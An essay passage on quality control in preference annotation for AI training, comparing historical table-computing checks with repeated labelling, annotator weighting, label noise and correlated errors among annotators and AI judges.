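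The instructions must specify what to do after the first mistake. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20 steps, gets step 7 wrong, and then reasons correctly from the wrong number. One annotator marks only step 7 as wrong. Another marks steps 7 to 20, because all of them contain false results. They agree on only seven of the 20 steps, or 35 per cent, although both found the same mistake. A simple rule is to stop at the first wrong step. This saves time and removes the ambiguity, but provides no information about the later steps.

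### Find-Fix-Verify

Some tasks are hard to put on a worksheet because the worker has to produce something new. Find-Fix-Verify is a routine for getting such work from online crowds, and its designers built it into a word processor for editing text. They had noticed that a worker who both finds and fixes problems may choose the easiest one and stop. One worker, given a paragraph full of mistakes, corrected a single misspelled word.

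The routine gives these jobs to different people. In a typical case, ten workers each mark passages that need attention, and the software keeps any passage that at least two of them marked. Three to five others each suggest a correction for it. Three to five new workers then vote on the suggestions, and nobody who wrote one may vote. A worker who would have skipped a difficult sentence now receives that sentence as the whole task.

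Splitting the work improved the result but did not make it reliable. The designers tested the routine on five texts containing 49 errors, and the workers found 33 and corrected 29. In a separate test on shortening text, 37 of 126 suggested edits were ungrammatical. The voters in the final step rejected only 19 of these, and also rejected 15 grammatical edits.

The same division could help with long answers in preference data. Some annotators would mark statements that might be false or dangerous, others would check those statements, and a third group would use the findings to compare the answers. The weak point is the first step, because nobody will check the advice about the fuse if the first group doesn't mark it.

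### A million voted steps

The most extreme test of divided work uses a language model in place of the human computers. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system called MAKER and gave it the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. When a single model worked on the puzzle alone, it went wrong within a few hundred steps.

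MAKER's organisation is much like Prony's. The researchers fixed the strategy in advance, as Prony's mathematicians chose the formulas. Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model had to give the next move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call, just as each line on a Cadastre form contained the values needed to produce the next line.

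Unlike Prony, the researchers corrected errors at every step. The software asked the same question repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, a required lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Suppose the model is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If the software accepts the first answer at each step, it has practically no chance of completing a million moves without error. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35 per cent, and a lead of three to 99.9 per cent. In the actual run, MAKER used a small, inexpensive model and made every move correctly.

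The votes have to be on small steps because long answers seldom match. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, two attempts at a single step will usually agree, but only about one attempt in 23,000 will get all 1,000 steps of a sequence right. Collecting enough matching votes on the whole sequence would therefore take far too many attempts.

The method also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, requiring a three-vote lead reduces its accuracy to 23 per cent. The same would happen with annotators if 60 per cent of them preferred the friendly advice about the stronger fuse. Breaking the comparison into smaller questions would help only if most people could answer those questions correctly.

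Errors must also be largely unrelated from one attempt to the next. In a preliminary test on 10,000 steps, two separate runs never failed on the same step. In the full run, though, a few steps were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong about 10 per cent of the time, against roughly 0.1 per cent for shorter ones. Discarding badly formatted answers also worked better than repairing them, because bad formatting was often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. A manager of annotators might likewise have someone redo a badly completed form instead of guessing what the annotator meant.

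It is less clear how far this result extends beyond puzzles. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents a theory of why splitting a task and checking the parts makes long chains reliable, and finds that MAKER fits it, but only in overall structure. The theory assumes that local checks are sound, and it does not cover debates between models, whose messages can be "soft, persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong". Many of the answers that annotators compare are more like those messages than like moves in a puzzle.

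### Judgments that do not split

A list of separate questions can miss qualities that belong to an answer as a whole. Suppose a rubric gives one point each for a clear next step, an explanation, a friendly tone and safe advice. In the kettle example, the short answer A earns two points, for its clear next step and its safety. The long answer B earns three, missing only the point for safety. Each score is right, but B gets the higher total even though following it could start a fire. Adding up the points ignores the fact that a clear next step has no value when the step is dangerous.

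Find-Fix-Verify had a similar problem with text. Two workers shortened different parts of the same passage, and because neither could see the other's edits, their cuts did not fit together. The routine also makes it hard for a skilled editor to reorganise a whole paragraph. A good editor working alone would have avoided the mismatched cuts and might have improved the passage more by reorganising it.

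One response is to split the work differently. The rubric could state that an unsafe answer loses regardless of its other scores. That solves the kettle case, but it requires the author to have foreseen the danger, and no author will foresee every combination. A more ambitious approach is factored cognition, in which people or models divide each hard question into smaller ones as they go, and others answer these without seeing the whole problem. Meyerson and colleagues had models do the dividing and report promising early results on multiplying long numbers. But multiplication has exact answers and a known way to combine the parts, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important tasks cannot be divided like this.

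For preference labels, it seems better to add narrow questions, such as a safety check, to the overall judgment than to replace that judgment with them. Labelers making an overall judgment can still catch things the narrow questions omit. If the preferred answer fails the safety check in 30 of 1,000 pairs, an experienced reviewer can read those 30 in full.

A manager can also test a proposed split before relying on it. Experienced reviewers choose the better answer overall in each of 200 pairs, while other annotators judge the same pairs using the separate questions. Suppose the two methods choose different winners in 20 pairs. If the longer answer wins under the separate questions in about half of those, the differences may only be slips and close calls. If it wins in 17 of the 20, the questions are probably rewarding length or leaving out something the reviewers noticed, and the manager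 should read those pairs and revise the questions before giving them to everyone.

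## Having the same item judged more than once

Good instructions and small steps reduce slips but don't eliminate them, so the computing offices paid for the same calculation twice and compared the results. Many human feedback pipelines also collect several labels for each item. However, two matching labels are much weaker evidence of a correct answer than two matching logarithms, mainly because labels have so few possible values.

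### Two computers and a comparer

Maskelyne gave each month of the Nautical Almanac to two people, a computer and what Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, calls the "anti-computer". Both followed written rules and used printed forms that split the calculation into steps and showed which of 14 books of tables to use for each value. A comparer then checked the two results against each other and dealt with the differences.

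During the Napoleonic Wars, the Board of Longitude paid comparers more than computers, £250 per almanac against £225, according to Colonial Williamsburg. At those rates, a year of tables cost about £700 with two computers and a comparer, roughly three times the £225 for one unchecked set. When the comparer Malachy Hitchins died in 1809, Mary Edwards briefly took over comparing six months of each year's tables while still computing six months, presumably the other six.

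Prony's office also calculated its tables twice. The calculators and computers duplicated their work, but the mathematicians who chose the formulas probably did not, so a poor choice of formula could affect both copies.

It is less clear how often the Mathematical Tables Project repeated its calculations. The range of three to ten times comes from the listener's notes, *David Grier, Lessons from the Ancient History of Crowd Sourcing*, and other accounts describe different checks. According to the NSA history, a separate group checked the results for errors. Roegel (2017), in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)*, reports that the staff compared about 80,000 of their logarithms with a British table, Thompson's *Logarithmetica Britannica*. They compared sums of ten entries, so about 8,000 comparisons covered them all, and found no error in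 either table.

Another WPA project, in Philadelphia, employed about 250 relief workers to make tables that Navy navigators could use to check their position in seconds. According to Time's *Azimuth Project*, the plan was for nine million computations, with two independent calculations of each value and then a check.

L. J. Comrie, who ran the Nautical Almanac Office in the 1930s, reportedly called double calculation "the worst possible method of identifying errors". The quotation comes from a contributor to the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing, who recalled it from memory. The complaint is reasonable where both computers use the same method and so share its errors, but double calculation works very well against unrelated slips.

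### Why matching results were strong evidence

Suppose two computers each work out the same ten-digit entries, and each gets one digit wrong in 1 per cent of them. There are 90 possible mistakes of this kind, because any of the ten digits can turn into any of nine others. If the slips are unrelated and all 90 are equally likely, the chance that both computers write the same wrong number is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 1/90 = 1/900,000

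In a table of 10,000 entries, one computer working alone would leave about 100 errors. Two computers would disagree on about 199 entries, which the comparer would then examine. There is about a 1 per cent chance that both would make the same error somewhere in the table, which the comparer would miss because their entries matched.

Real errors are less evenly spread. If half of the errors on an entry come from forgetting the same carry, both computers will write the same wrong number about once in 40,000 entries, more than 20 times as often as with evenly spread errors. Even then, there is only about a one-in-five chance that at least one error in the table goes undetected.

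### Labels with two options

When annotators choose between two answers, there is only one wrong choice, so two annotators who are both wrong always agree. Suppose the question has a correct choice, as when annotators are asked which answer gives dangerous advice, and each annotator is wrong 25 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 56.25 per cent of items and both wrong on 6.25 per cent. They will agree on 62.5 per cent of items, and a tenth of the labels they agree on will be wrong.

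They will also disagree far more often than the two computers did. On 10,000 items, someone has to deal with 3,750 mismatches instead of 199.

The usual remedy is to ask more people and take the majority's answer. This works well with annotators who are already accurate and poorly with those who are not:

| Annotators per item | Wrong majorities if each annotator errs 10% of the time | If each errs 25% of the time | If each errs 40% of the time |
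|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 15.6% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 10.4% | 31.7% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 26.7% |

A manager who wants a majority of three needs a third label only when the first two differ. If annotators err 25 per cent of the time, 37.5 per cent of items need the third label, so 10,000 items take 23,750 labels instead of 30,000. This is close to Maskelyne's arrangement. *Crowdsourcing* (Bernstein, 2013), a Stanford lecture slide deck, compares the Almanac with online work in which two people answer separately and a third settles their differences.

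### Asking for answers that can differ in more ways

Two-way labels become more informative when annotators also have to mark a specific part of the text. Suppose the two kettle answers contain 20 sentences between them and, under the guideline, each annotator has to mark the most harmful one. If each annotator still errs 25 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are spread evenly over the 19 wrong sentences, only about 0.6 per cent of their matching answers will be wrong, compared with 10 per cent for the two-way choice. The annotators will agree slightly less often, on 57 per cent of items instead of 62.5.

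In practice, people will choose some wrong sentences more often than others. If half of all mistakes are choices of the same wrong sentence, about 3 per cent of the matches will be wrong, which is still far better than 10 per cent.

Numbers have the same advantage. If two people separately calculate that a 2,300-watt kettle on a 230-volt supply draws 10 amps, they are unlikely to have reached that figure through unrelated mistakes. Adding options to a preference scale probably helps less. An annotator who misjudges a pair that deserves "A slightly better" is most likely to choose a neighbouring option, which makes two annotators who are both wrong more likely to agree.

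Corrected text can vary more than any other kind of answer. Two good editors may repair the same sentence in different words, so software that looks for exact matches will report a disagreement where there is none. It seems easier to have annotators mark the fault first, compare their marks, and then collect the corrections separately.

### Weighting annotators by their accuracy

A majority vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each person's accuracy from the labels themselves, without any known answers. Ipeirotis, in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, a talk on labelling through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, sets out the procedure:

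1. Treat the majority's answer to each item as correct for the time being.
2. Count how often each annotator departs from those answers, and use this as the annotator's error rate.
3. Work out the probability of each answer again, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

For the third step, suppose one annotator is right 90 per cent of the time and two others are right 60 per cent of the time. The most accurate annotator chooses A and the others choose B. If A is correct, the chance of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If B is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. Assuming that A and B were equally likely beforehand, A has an 80 per cent chance of being correct, even though two of the three annotators chose B.

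Repeating the calculation also matters, because later passes can change which label the method chooses. Suppose three annotators, Xenia, Yusuf and Zoe, label the same 100 pairs. They all agree on 60. Xenia is outvoted on 5, Yusuf on 10 and Zoe on 25, so the first pass sets their error rates at 5, 10 and 25 per cent. With those rates, Xenia has a 41 per cent chance of being right on each of the five pairs where the others outvoted her. The method therefore counts only part of those five as her errors and the rest as errors by Yusuf and Zoe. This lowers her error rate and raises theirs, which makes her more likely to be right on those pairs in the next pass. The rates eventually settle at about 2, 14 and 29 per cent. Xenia then has a 79 per cent chance of being right on each of the five pairs, and the method chooses her label over the majority's on all of them.

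A hundred pairs are too few to rely on this result. If three labels had been different, so that the others outvoted Xenia on eight pairs instead of five and 57 were unanimous, her chance of being right on the disputed pairs would settle at 43 per cent and the majority would stand. Annotators need to share many more items before anyone uses the weights to overrule a vote.

The full method estimates a separate error rate for each kind of item, because a single overall rate can be misleading. Ipeirotis gives the example of sorting websites when 85 per cent are suitable for everyone and 15 per cent are pornographic. A worker who marks every site as suitable, without looking, is wrong 15 per cent of the time. A conscientious worker who gets 80 per cent of each kind right is wrong 20 per cent of the time and looks worse. The same problem can arise when annotators judge safety. If 40 of 1,000 answers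 are unsafe, an annotator who calls every answer safe misses all 40 but has an error rate of only 4 per cent.

A worker who makes many errors can still be useful. The chief executive of AdSafe, an advertising company that Ipeirotis worked with, rated sites on a four-level scale and was far stricter than the standard. In the example, he gives the wrong rating 73 per cent of the time, but his mistakes are regular enough that most can be corrected. Sites he rates "parental guidance" are always suitable for everyone, and his "pornographic" ratings are always right. Only his "restricted" rating is ambiguous. A manager who ranked workers by raw error rate would dismiss him and keep the worker who rated sites without looking at them.

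The scoring that Ipeirotis proposes takes account of this by asking how much uncertainty remains once the manager knows what a worker said. In a simplified case with four equally common categories, a label from someone who always gives the same rating leaves each category at 25 per cent. If the manager guessed a category in proportion to those probabilities, the guess would be wrong 75 per cent of the time. A good worker's label might leave one category at 99 per cent and another at 1 per cent, and the same kind of guess would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time. The quality score compares the two:

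quality = 1 − (expected error after this worker's label) / (expected error after an uninformative label)

Here the good worker scores about 0.97 and the uninformative one scores 0.

All of this depends on annotators making their mistakes independently. If Xenia and Yusuf both like friendly answers and only Zoe reads the advice about the fuse, the method will rate Zoe as the least accurate. The method also needs items with a correct answer. On a question of taste, it will give low weight to anyone whose taste is unusual.

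### Questions that most people get wrong

Majority voting fails when the most popular answer is wrong. Sun, Dance and colleagues ran into this in *How to Assure the Quality of Human Computation Tasks*, when they asked online workers to translate Chinese idioms. One idiom literally describes drawing a tiger and ending up with something like a dog, and means to attempt something beyond one's ability and fail. Only a minority of workers gave that meaning. Others translated the words literally, and some wrote nonsense.

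The researchers expected people to be better at recognising a good translation than at producing one, so they held a tournament. They first removed duplicates so that popular answers would have no initial advantage. In each round, the software drew 30 random pairs of translations, one worker chose the better of each pair, and the 30 winners formed the pool for the next round. The correct translation started in the minority but made up about 90 per cent of the pool after five rounds.

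A modest preference is enough to produce this result. When workers compared the correct translation with the best literal one, they chose the correct one 68.75 per cent of the time. If only these two remained, each with half of the pool, the correct one's expected share would grow over five rounds to 59, 68, 77, 83 and 88 per cent, because it wins most mixed pairs and always wins when a pair contains two copies of it.

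However, the tournament requires 180 small tasks for one phrase, made up of 30 translations and five rounds of 30 comparisons. Sun and colleagues also simulated a version that drops a translation after a set number of losses. With the limit at 18 losses, it found the right answer in all six simulated runs and needed about 12 per cent fewer comparisons than four rounds of the tournament. With the limit at 16, it failed in one of the six runs.

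A tournament could help with demonstrations or corrections, which annotators have to write. It helps much less with preference labels, which are already comparisons. As with MAKER's votes, more rounds only make the majority's choice more certain to win, whether or not that choice is right.

### More labels per item or more items

The makers of an almanac had to fill in every entry, because a navigator would need the entry for a particular night. They could not leave out some entries to calculate others three times. A reward model learns from the pattern across many items, so no single item in its training set is essential. A manager who can afford 30,000 judgments can therefore buy one label each for 30,000 items, or three labels each for 10,000.

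Crowd labour was once so cheap that having several workers judge the same item looked like a bargain. Ipeirotis reported that a student paid $15 an hour classified 200 websites per hour, while Mechanical Turk provided 2,500 classifications per hour for $12. One label from the student cost as much as about 15 from the crowd.

Even so, repeating labels was not always the better use of money. In 2008 Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis used classifiers, models that sort items into categories, to study the choice between labelling more items and collecting more labels per item. Ipeirotis's rule of thumb from their results is to collect one label each on more items when annotators are right at least 85 per cent of the time, and several labels per item when they are right only 60 to 70 per cent of the time. If every item has a right answer, the InstructGPT labelers' agreement rate implies an accuracy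 of about 84 per cent, close to the 85 per cent threshold.

This rule should not be applied directly to a large preference dataset. One of the classifier tests that Ipeirotis shows used at most 300 examples from a mushroom dataset. A classifier trained on so few items may memorise the wrong labels, while a reward model trained on tens of thousands is more likely to average them out.

By a rough calculation, single labels are better for larger datasets. If a right label counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, single labels with a 25 per cent error rate average 0.5. A majority of three such labels is wrong 15.6 per cent of the time and averages 0.69. When each item reveals only a little about what people prefer, the value of a dataset grows roughly with the number of items multiplied by the square of this average. By that measure, 30,000 items labelled once are worth about 7,500 perfectly labelled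 ones, and 10,000 items labelled three times are worth about 4,700.

This assumes that new items cost nothing. If preparing an item costs as much as one judgment, the budget for 30,000 single-label items will buy 15,000 items with three labels each, and the two datasets will be worth about the same. If preparing an item costs twice as much as a judgment, the triple-labeled dataset will be worth more. Single labels therefore suit prompts that are easy to collect and answers that a model can write cheaply. Repeated labels make more sense when each item is a rare medical question or a long record of an AI system's work.

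A manager can also decide item by item whether to collect more labels. Sheng and colleagues proposed using the labels already collected to choose which items to label again. An item with six matching labels needs no more, but one split three to three is a candidate for another. This saves money on items with a right answer, but it can waste a lot on matters of taste, because the most evenly divided items keep getting new labels and are never settled.

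Checking labels in groups also saves money. The blogger Stucchio describes how a former employer had one worker label each item and then sorted the items by label. A second worker saw a group and answered a single question, such as whether every woman in the photographs was a brunette. Like the New York computers' sums of ten, this replaced many small comparisons with one. If the first worker mislabels 2 per cent of photographs, about 67 per cent of groups of 20 will be entirely correct. A careful checker will pass those in one step, and only the other groups will need further work.

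The saving depends on how quickly the second worker can check the group. Twenty photographs take a few seconds, but twenty long answers about household wiring take nearly as long to check together as one at a time. Stucchio expects both workers to get the same item wrong mainly in difficult cases, such as auburn hair, and those are the labels that most need a second opinion.

### Noise in training data and in test data

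As the misclicks on the kettle question showed, random slips make a preference look weaker but don't reverse it unless more than half of the clicks go wrong. In general, if a share p of annotators truly prefers answer A, and each click goes wrong with probability e, the share of labels that favour A will be:

e + (1 − 2e) × p

By the same rough measure as before, a dataset needs about 1.6 times as many labels to make up for the lost precision when 10 per cent of them are wrong, 4 times as many when 25 per cent are wrong, and 25 times as many when 40 per cent are wrong.

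More labels will not repair the size of the score gaps, though. The table shows the difference in score between two answers for a reward model that fits the labels exactly:

| Annotators who truly prefer A | Score gap with no slips | Score gap with 10% slips |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 2.19 |

Mild preferences hardly change, but the strongest ones shrink by two-thirds. If 10 per cent of judgments are slips, the gap between two answers' scores can never exceed 2.2, however bad the worse answer is. This could matter in reinforcement learning, where the model is trained to raise its total score. A friendly tone is unlikely to make up for a 6.9-point penalty for dangerous advice, but a friendly tone and a clear layout together might make up for a penalty of only 2.2. Real reward models don't fit each pair separately, so they may recover some of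 the difference from similar items.

Repeated labels therefore help more on safety questions than the earlier calculation suggests. If five annotators judge each pair and the majority decides, the gap in the last row rises from 2.2 to about 4.7. Majority voting would also exaggerate mild preferences, so it suits questions with a correct answer better than questions of taste.

Test data are much more like an almanac, because each reference answer directly determines whether a model gains or loses a mark. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 50 of the reference answers are wrong. A model that answers 99 per cent correctly will lose about 10 marks through its own mistakes and about 50 through mistakes in the test. Adding more questions of the same quality would not help, since the same share of the new reference answers would be wrong. As models improve, mistakes in the test account for a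 larger share of the marks they lose.

It therefore makes sense to use repeated judgments on the test items first. With 30,000 judgments, a manager could collect five labels for each of 1,000 test items, one label for each of 24,000 training items, and a second label for 1,000 of the training items. The manager could use the second labels to estimate the agreement rate to within about three percentage points, which is precise enough to notice if the work gets much worse.

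Five labels per test item are enough only if the annotators are good. If each annotator errs 10 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong on about 9 of the 1,000 items, but if each errs 25 per cent of the time, it will be wrong on about 104. Even nine labels per item would then leave 49 errors, so the money for extra labels is better spent on specialists, or on rewriting the questions so that annotators have to give a number or point to a sentence.

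## Keeping repeated judgments independent

A second judgment is useful only if it can be right when the first one is wrong. If two people copy the same error from a book, or make the same mistake at an awkward step, their answers will match, and the person comparing them will have no reason to look further. Table makers had both problems. Annotators can also make the same mistake by asking the same chatbot.

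### Tables copied from one another

In 1825 Thomas Colby needed about 250 sets of reliable logarithm tables for a new survey of Ireland he was preparing. According to Campbell-Kelly (1987), in *Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)*, Colby encouraged the mathematician Charles Babbage, who was already designing a machine to calculate and print tables, to produce them. People usually tested a table by comparing it with tables by other authors, because they thought separate computers would rarely make the same mistake. This time the comparison found six errors that several tables shared.

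A wider search found the same six errors in 13 sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, and in six more from Paris, Gouda, Avignon, Berlin and Florence. The Royal Society's set in Chinese characters had them too. The science writer Dionysius Lardner told this story in *The calculating engine* (1834), an article about Babbage's machine that Project Gutenberg lists under Babbage's name.

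The earliest of these tables was Vlacq's, from 1628, and one of the six errors is very strong evidence that the later tables descended from it, because nobody would repeat that error by calculating. The last five digits of two neighbouring logarithms should have been 35475 and 10836, but Vlacq's book has 35875 and 10436. Lardner explained that an 8 and a 4 came loose during printing and the pressmen put each back in the other's place.

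The error even spread to tables that left out the swapped digits. A seven-place table drops the last three digits of a ten-place logarithm and rounds what remains:

| | Correct digits | Correct rounding | Vlacq's digits | Rounding from Vlacq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First logarithm | 35475 | 35 | 35875 | 36 |
| Second logarithm | 10836 | 11 | 10436 | 10 |

Lardner counted 16 seven-place tables with these wrong endings. On these entries, 16 matching tables were no better evidence than one.

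Campbell-Kelly explains that for almost 300 years every published logarithm table came, directly or indirectly, from Vlacq's or from Henry Briggs's of 1624. Recalculating the logarithms was too much work, so compilers, including Babbage, edited and corrected the old numbers. Babbage had a typesetter reset Callet's French table, and his readers compared the proofs with Callet and several other tables. They found 32 errors in the last reading before the printer cast the pages into metal plates, and eight more afterwards. Comparing the proofs with older books was a good way to find the typesetter's new errors, but it could not expose an error that all those books had inherited.

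Comparing a table with one calculated independently could expose its errors. *Babbage's Calculating Machine* (Marshall, 1873) describes Michael Taylor's logarithms of 1792, which makers of navigators' almanacs had used for forty years when someone compared them with unpublished tables calculated in France. The French tables were presumably Prony's, which his staff had calculated from scratch. The comparison revealed 19 errors.

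### The same mistake without copying

Eighteen of those 19 errors were mistakes in carrying. In 11 places someone had forgotten to carry, and in seven someone had carried when there was nothing to carry. The remaining error was a 9 that the printer had set upside down. When most errors are of one kind, two people who work separately are more likely to make the same one.

The best-documented case is in a star catalogue that the Astronomical Society published. Two computers separately calculated the right ascension (east–west position in the sky) of the star χ Cephei. Their results agreed in every figure, but both were wrong. William Stratford, who later ran the Nautical Almanac, examined the catalogue carefully and missed the error. The astronomer Francis Baily then noticed a discrepancy and recalculated the position, but got the same wrong result. He found the mistake only when he went over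 the calculation again.

If slips were unrelated and evenly spread, as in the earlier example, three people would write the same wrong number about once in eight billion entries. Something in this calculation must have made the mistake more likely. Baily made it even though he was looking for an error.

Lardner also wrote that three or more of Prony's computers, working separately, had often returned the same wrong number. The evidence for this is much weaker, because he was writing about forty years after the event and gave no source, saying only that he had "reason to know" it.

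Lardner also had a motive to exaggerate. Swade, in *Automatic Computation*, traces the article to a lecture tour in early 1834. The societies that hosted the lectures thought Babbage's machine too scientific for a popular audience, so Lardner played down the mathematics and presented the errors in tables as a scandal. The worse human computing looked, the more the country seemed to need the machine. But Swade adds that Babbage supplied most of the article's technical material, so Lardner may have had good information about Prony's office.

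The claim is at least plausible. Prony's computers worked from sheets that the calculators had prepared, and if a sheet started with a wrong difference, everyone who added correctly would finish with the same wrong logarithm. The copied errors and the star catalogue depend less on Lardner's word, because the old tables survive for anyone to check, and for χ Cephei he cited an account in the Astronomical Society's *Memoirs*.

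Even so, duplicate computation caught errors. In 1821 Babbage and his friend John Herschel compared two computers' results for the same society, and the errors they found so dismayed Babbage that he wished steam had done the work.

### Two manuscripts made to match

Prony's two manuscripts share wrong values and odd choices about which differences to use. Roegel thinks it unlikely that separate computers would keep making the same odd choices by chance. When the two calculations disagreed, the office must have redone one of them until they matched. Many later corrections also appear in both copies, on strips of paper glued over the old figures.

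Changing one copy to match the other did not make them right, and it hid where the two calculations had differed. The main exception is the first 10,000 logarithms, which the office may never have compared, so later readers can learn the most by comparing the manuscripts there.

The same thing can happen to annotations. Suppose two annotators disagree on 300 of 1,000 items and then discuss them until they agree on every one. A manager who calculates the agreement rate from the final labels will get 100 per cent. The useful figure is the 70 per cent from before the discussion, and the manager can calculate it only if the software has kept the original labels.

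Prony's office had a more careful plan for checking printed proofs, which Roegel found in a report of January 1795. Eight correctors would work in two groups of four. One group would check a page, with two people holding the two manuscripts and two holding printed proofs. The other group would repeat the check the next day with fresh proofs. If the corrections on all four proofs did not match, the office would lock the proofs away, have the page printed again and start over, so nobody could settle the matter by copying the first group's marks. Roegel does not know how much of this plan the office carried out.

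### Calculating by a different method

Lardner considered separate computers the best check on a calculation, and "still more decisive" if they used different methods. Edward Sang, the Edinburgh critic of Prony's tables, took this approach in his own. He calculated each prime number's logarithm through two different sets of other primes, according to *Remarks on the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometrical Tables*. He also recorded every step and noted beside each prime where to find its calculation, so anyone could trace a disagreement to its source.

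The number 17 shows how such a check works. Its square, 289, is one more than 288, which is 2⁵ × 3². Twice 17 is 34, which is one less than 35, or 5 × 7. This gives two routes to the logarithm:

log 17 = ½ × (5 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log(289/288))

log 17 = log 5 + log 7 − log 2 − log(35/34)

A computer can work out the logarithms of 289/288 and 35/34 from a short series because both fractions are close to 1. Either result, combined with the logarithms of smaller primes, gives 1.230449 for the base-10 logarithm of 17.

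Suppose the computer's source has a wrong digit in the logarithm of 3, 0.477131 instead of 0.477121. The first route gives 1.230459 and the second still gives 1.230449, so the computer knows that something is wrong. Two people who used the first route and the same source would have agreed on 1.230459. Comparing the routes also exposes an error in the logarithm of 2, even though both use it, because a value that is too high makes the first result too high and the second too low.

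A second method therefore helps even when the same person does both calculations. It can also show how far to trust a result. Prony's two ways of rounding, for example, gave results 18 units apart at the end of the first run of logarithms. Two computers who both rounded at every step would have agreed exactly, but both would have been 12 units out. If the office had deliberately given each computer a different way of rounding, the gap would have shown that the last two digits were unreliable. The comparer would have needed a tolerance, though, or every harmless gap would have looked like a mistake.

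### What related judgments are worth

The strength of the link between two people's errors is their correlation, r. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the two people always make the same errors. If each of n people gives a rating with error variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is r, the error in their average rating has this variance:

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

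For unrelated errors it would be σ²/n. The n related ratings are therefore worth as much as this smaller number of unrelated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Raters | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, five raters are equivalent to about 2.3 independent raters, and adding more can never raise that figure above 3.3. Three raters with a correlation of 0.1 are more useful than five with a correlation of 0.3, so a manager may gain more by making the judgments less correlated than by buying extra ones.

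The r in this formula is the correlation between errors, not between labels. Two excellent annotators will give nearly the same labels because both are usually right, and that is no reason to count them as one. To measure r, a manager needs items with known answers. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 of these and each gets 200 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 40 items. If both are in fact wrong on 88, the correlation is:

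r = (0.088 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.3

The formula also doesn't account for any bias that shifts every rating equally. If all the raters score every answer ten points too high, their average will be ten points too high, even though r can still be 0.

Shared errors also make majority votes less reliable. If five annotators each err independently on 20 per cent of two-way questions, the majority will be wrong on 5.8 per cent. Suppose instead that all five follow the same hint on 30 per cent of the questions, and that the hint is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The correlation between their errors is then 0.3, and the majority is wrong on about 10 per cent of questions. Even with a thousand annotators it would be wrong on 6 per cent, because adding annotators doesn't correct the answers when everyone follows a wrong hint.

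### How annotators come to share mistakes

An annotator who is unsure about the kettle could paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. Suppose five annotators each do this on half of their items, picked independently, and the chatbot always gives the same verdict on the same item. Any two will both copy it on a quarter of the items. If the chatbot errs as often as they do, the correlation between their errors is 0.25, and the five count as 2.5 independent annotators. If they copy it on nine items out of ten, the correlation is 0.81 and they count as 1.2.

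The chatbot may well be more accurate than the annotators. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, five people who always copy it will be wrong on 5 per cent of items, slightly better than the 5.8 per cent from five unaided people. But the company will have paid five people for labels the chatbot could have produced alone. The labels will also be much less useful for checking AI, since a model that makes the same mistakes as the chatbot will look correct. It seems better to collect the chatbot's answers openly and store them separately from the human labels.

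A rule against using chatbots is hard to enforce when people work from home, and Maskelyne had similar trouble knowing who did his calculations. Daston describes how the Almanac's computers did piecework at home, often with relatives involved. Mary Edwards did most of her husband's work, and according to Colonial Williamsburg, her daughters later helped with hers. The Almanac seems to have gained from her skill. But if Maskelyne had sent both copies of a month's work to such a household under two names, one person could have produced both. Likewise, one person or one chatbot may be behind two annotator accounts. If two annotators repeatedly choose the same wrong answers on items with known answers, or explain their choices in nearly the same words, the manager should look into it.

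Training can cause shared mistakes too. If the better answer is the longer one in every practice example, trainees may learn to choose by length, and later training of the AI model will reinforce the habit. A manager can test for this by teaching two groups the same guideline with different examples and having both then label the same new items. If people agree 80 per cent of the time within each group but only 70 per cent across groups, some of their agreement probably comes from the examples.

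AI judges can be wrong together for similar reasons. Two models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, or one may have trained on the other's answers. Their makers' names therefore say little about whether one can check the other. What matters is how often the second judge is right on the items that the first gets wrong. Suppose judge A gets 50 of 500 two-way test items wrong, and a manager is choosing a second judge:

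| | Total errors | Errors shared with A | Disagreements with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge B | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Judge C | 60 | 8 | 94 |

Judge B is more accurate, but C is the better check on A. Pairing A with B leaves 30 errors that both judges agree on, while pairing A with C leaves 8. Using C instead of B catches 22 more of A's errors, but the manager must pay someone to settle 64 more disagreements. That is probably worth the money for a test set but too expensive for a million training labels.

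### Whether a reviewer should see the first answer

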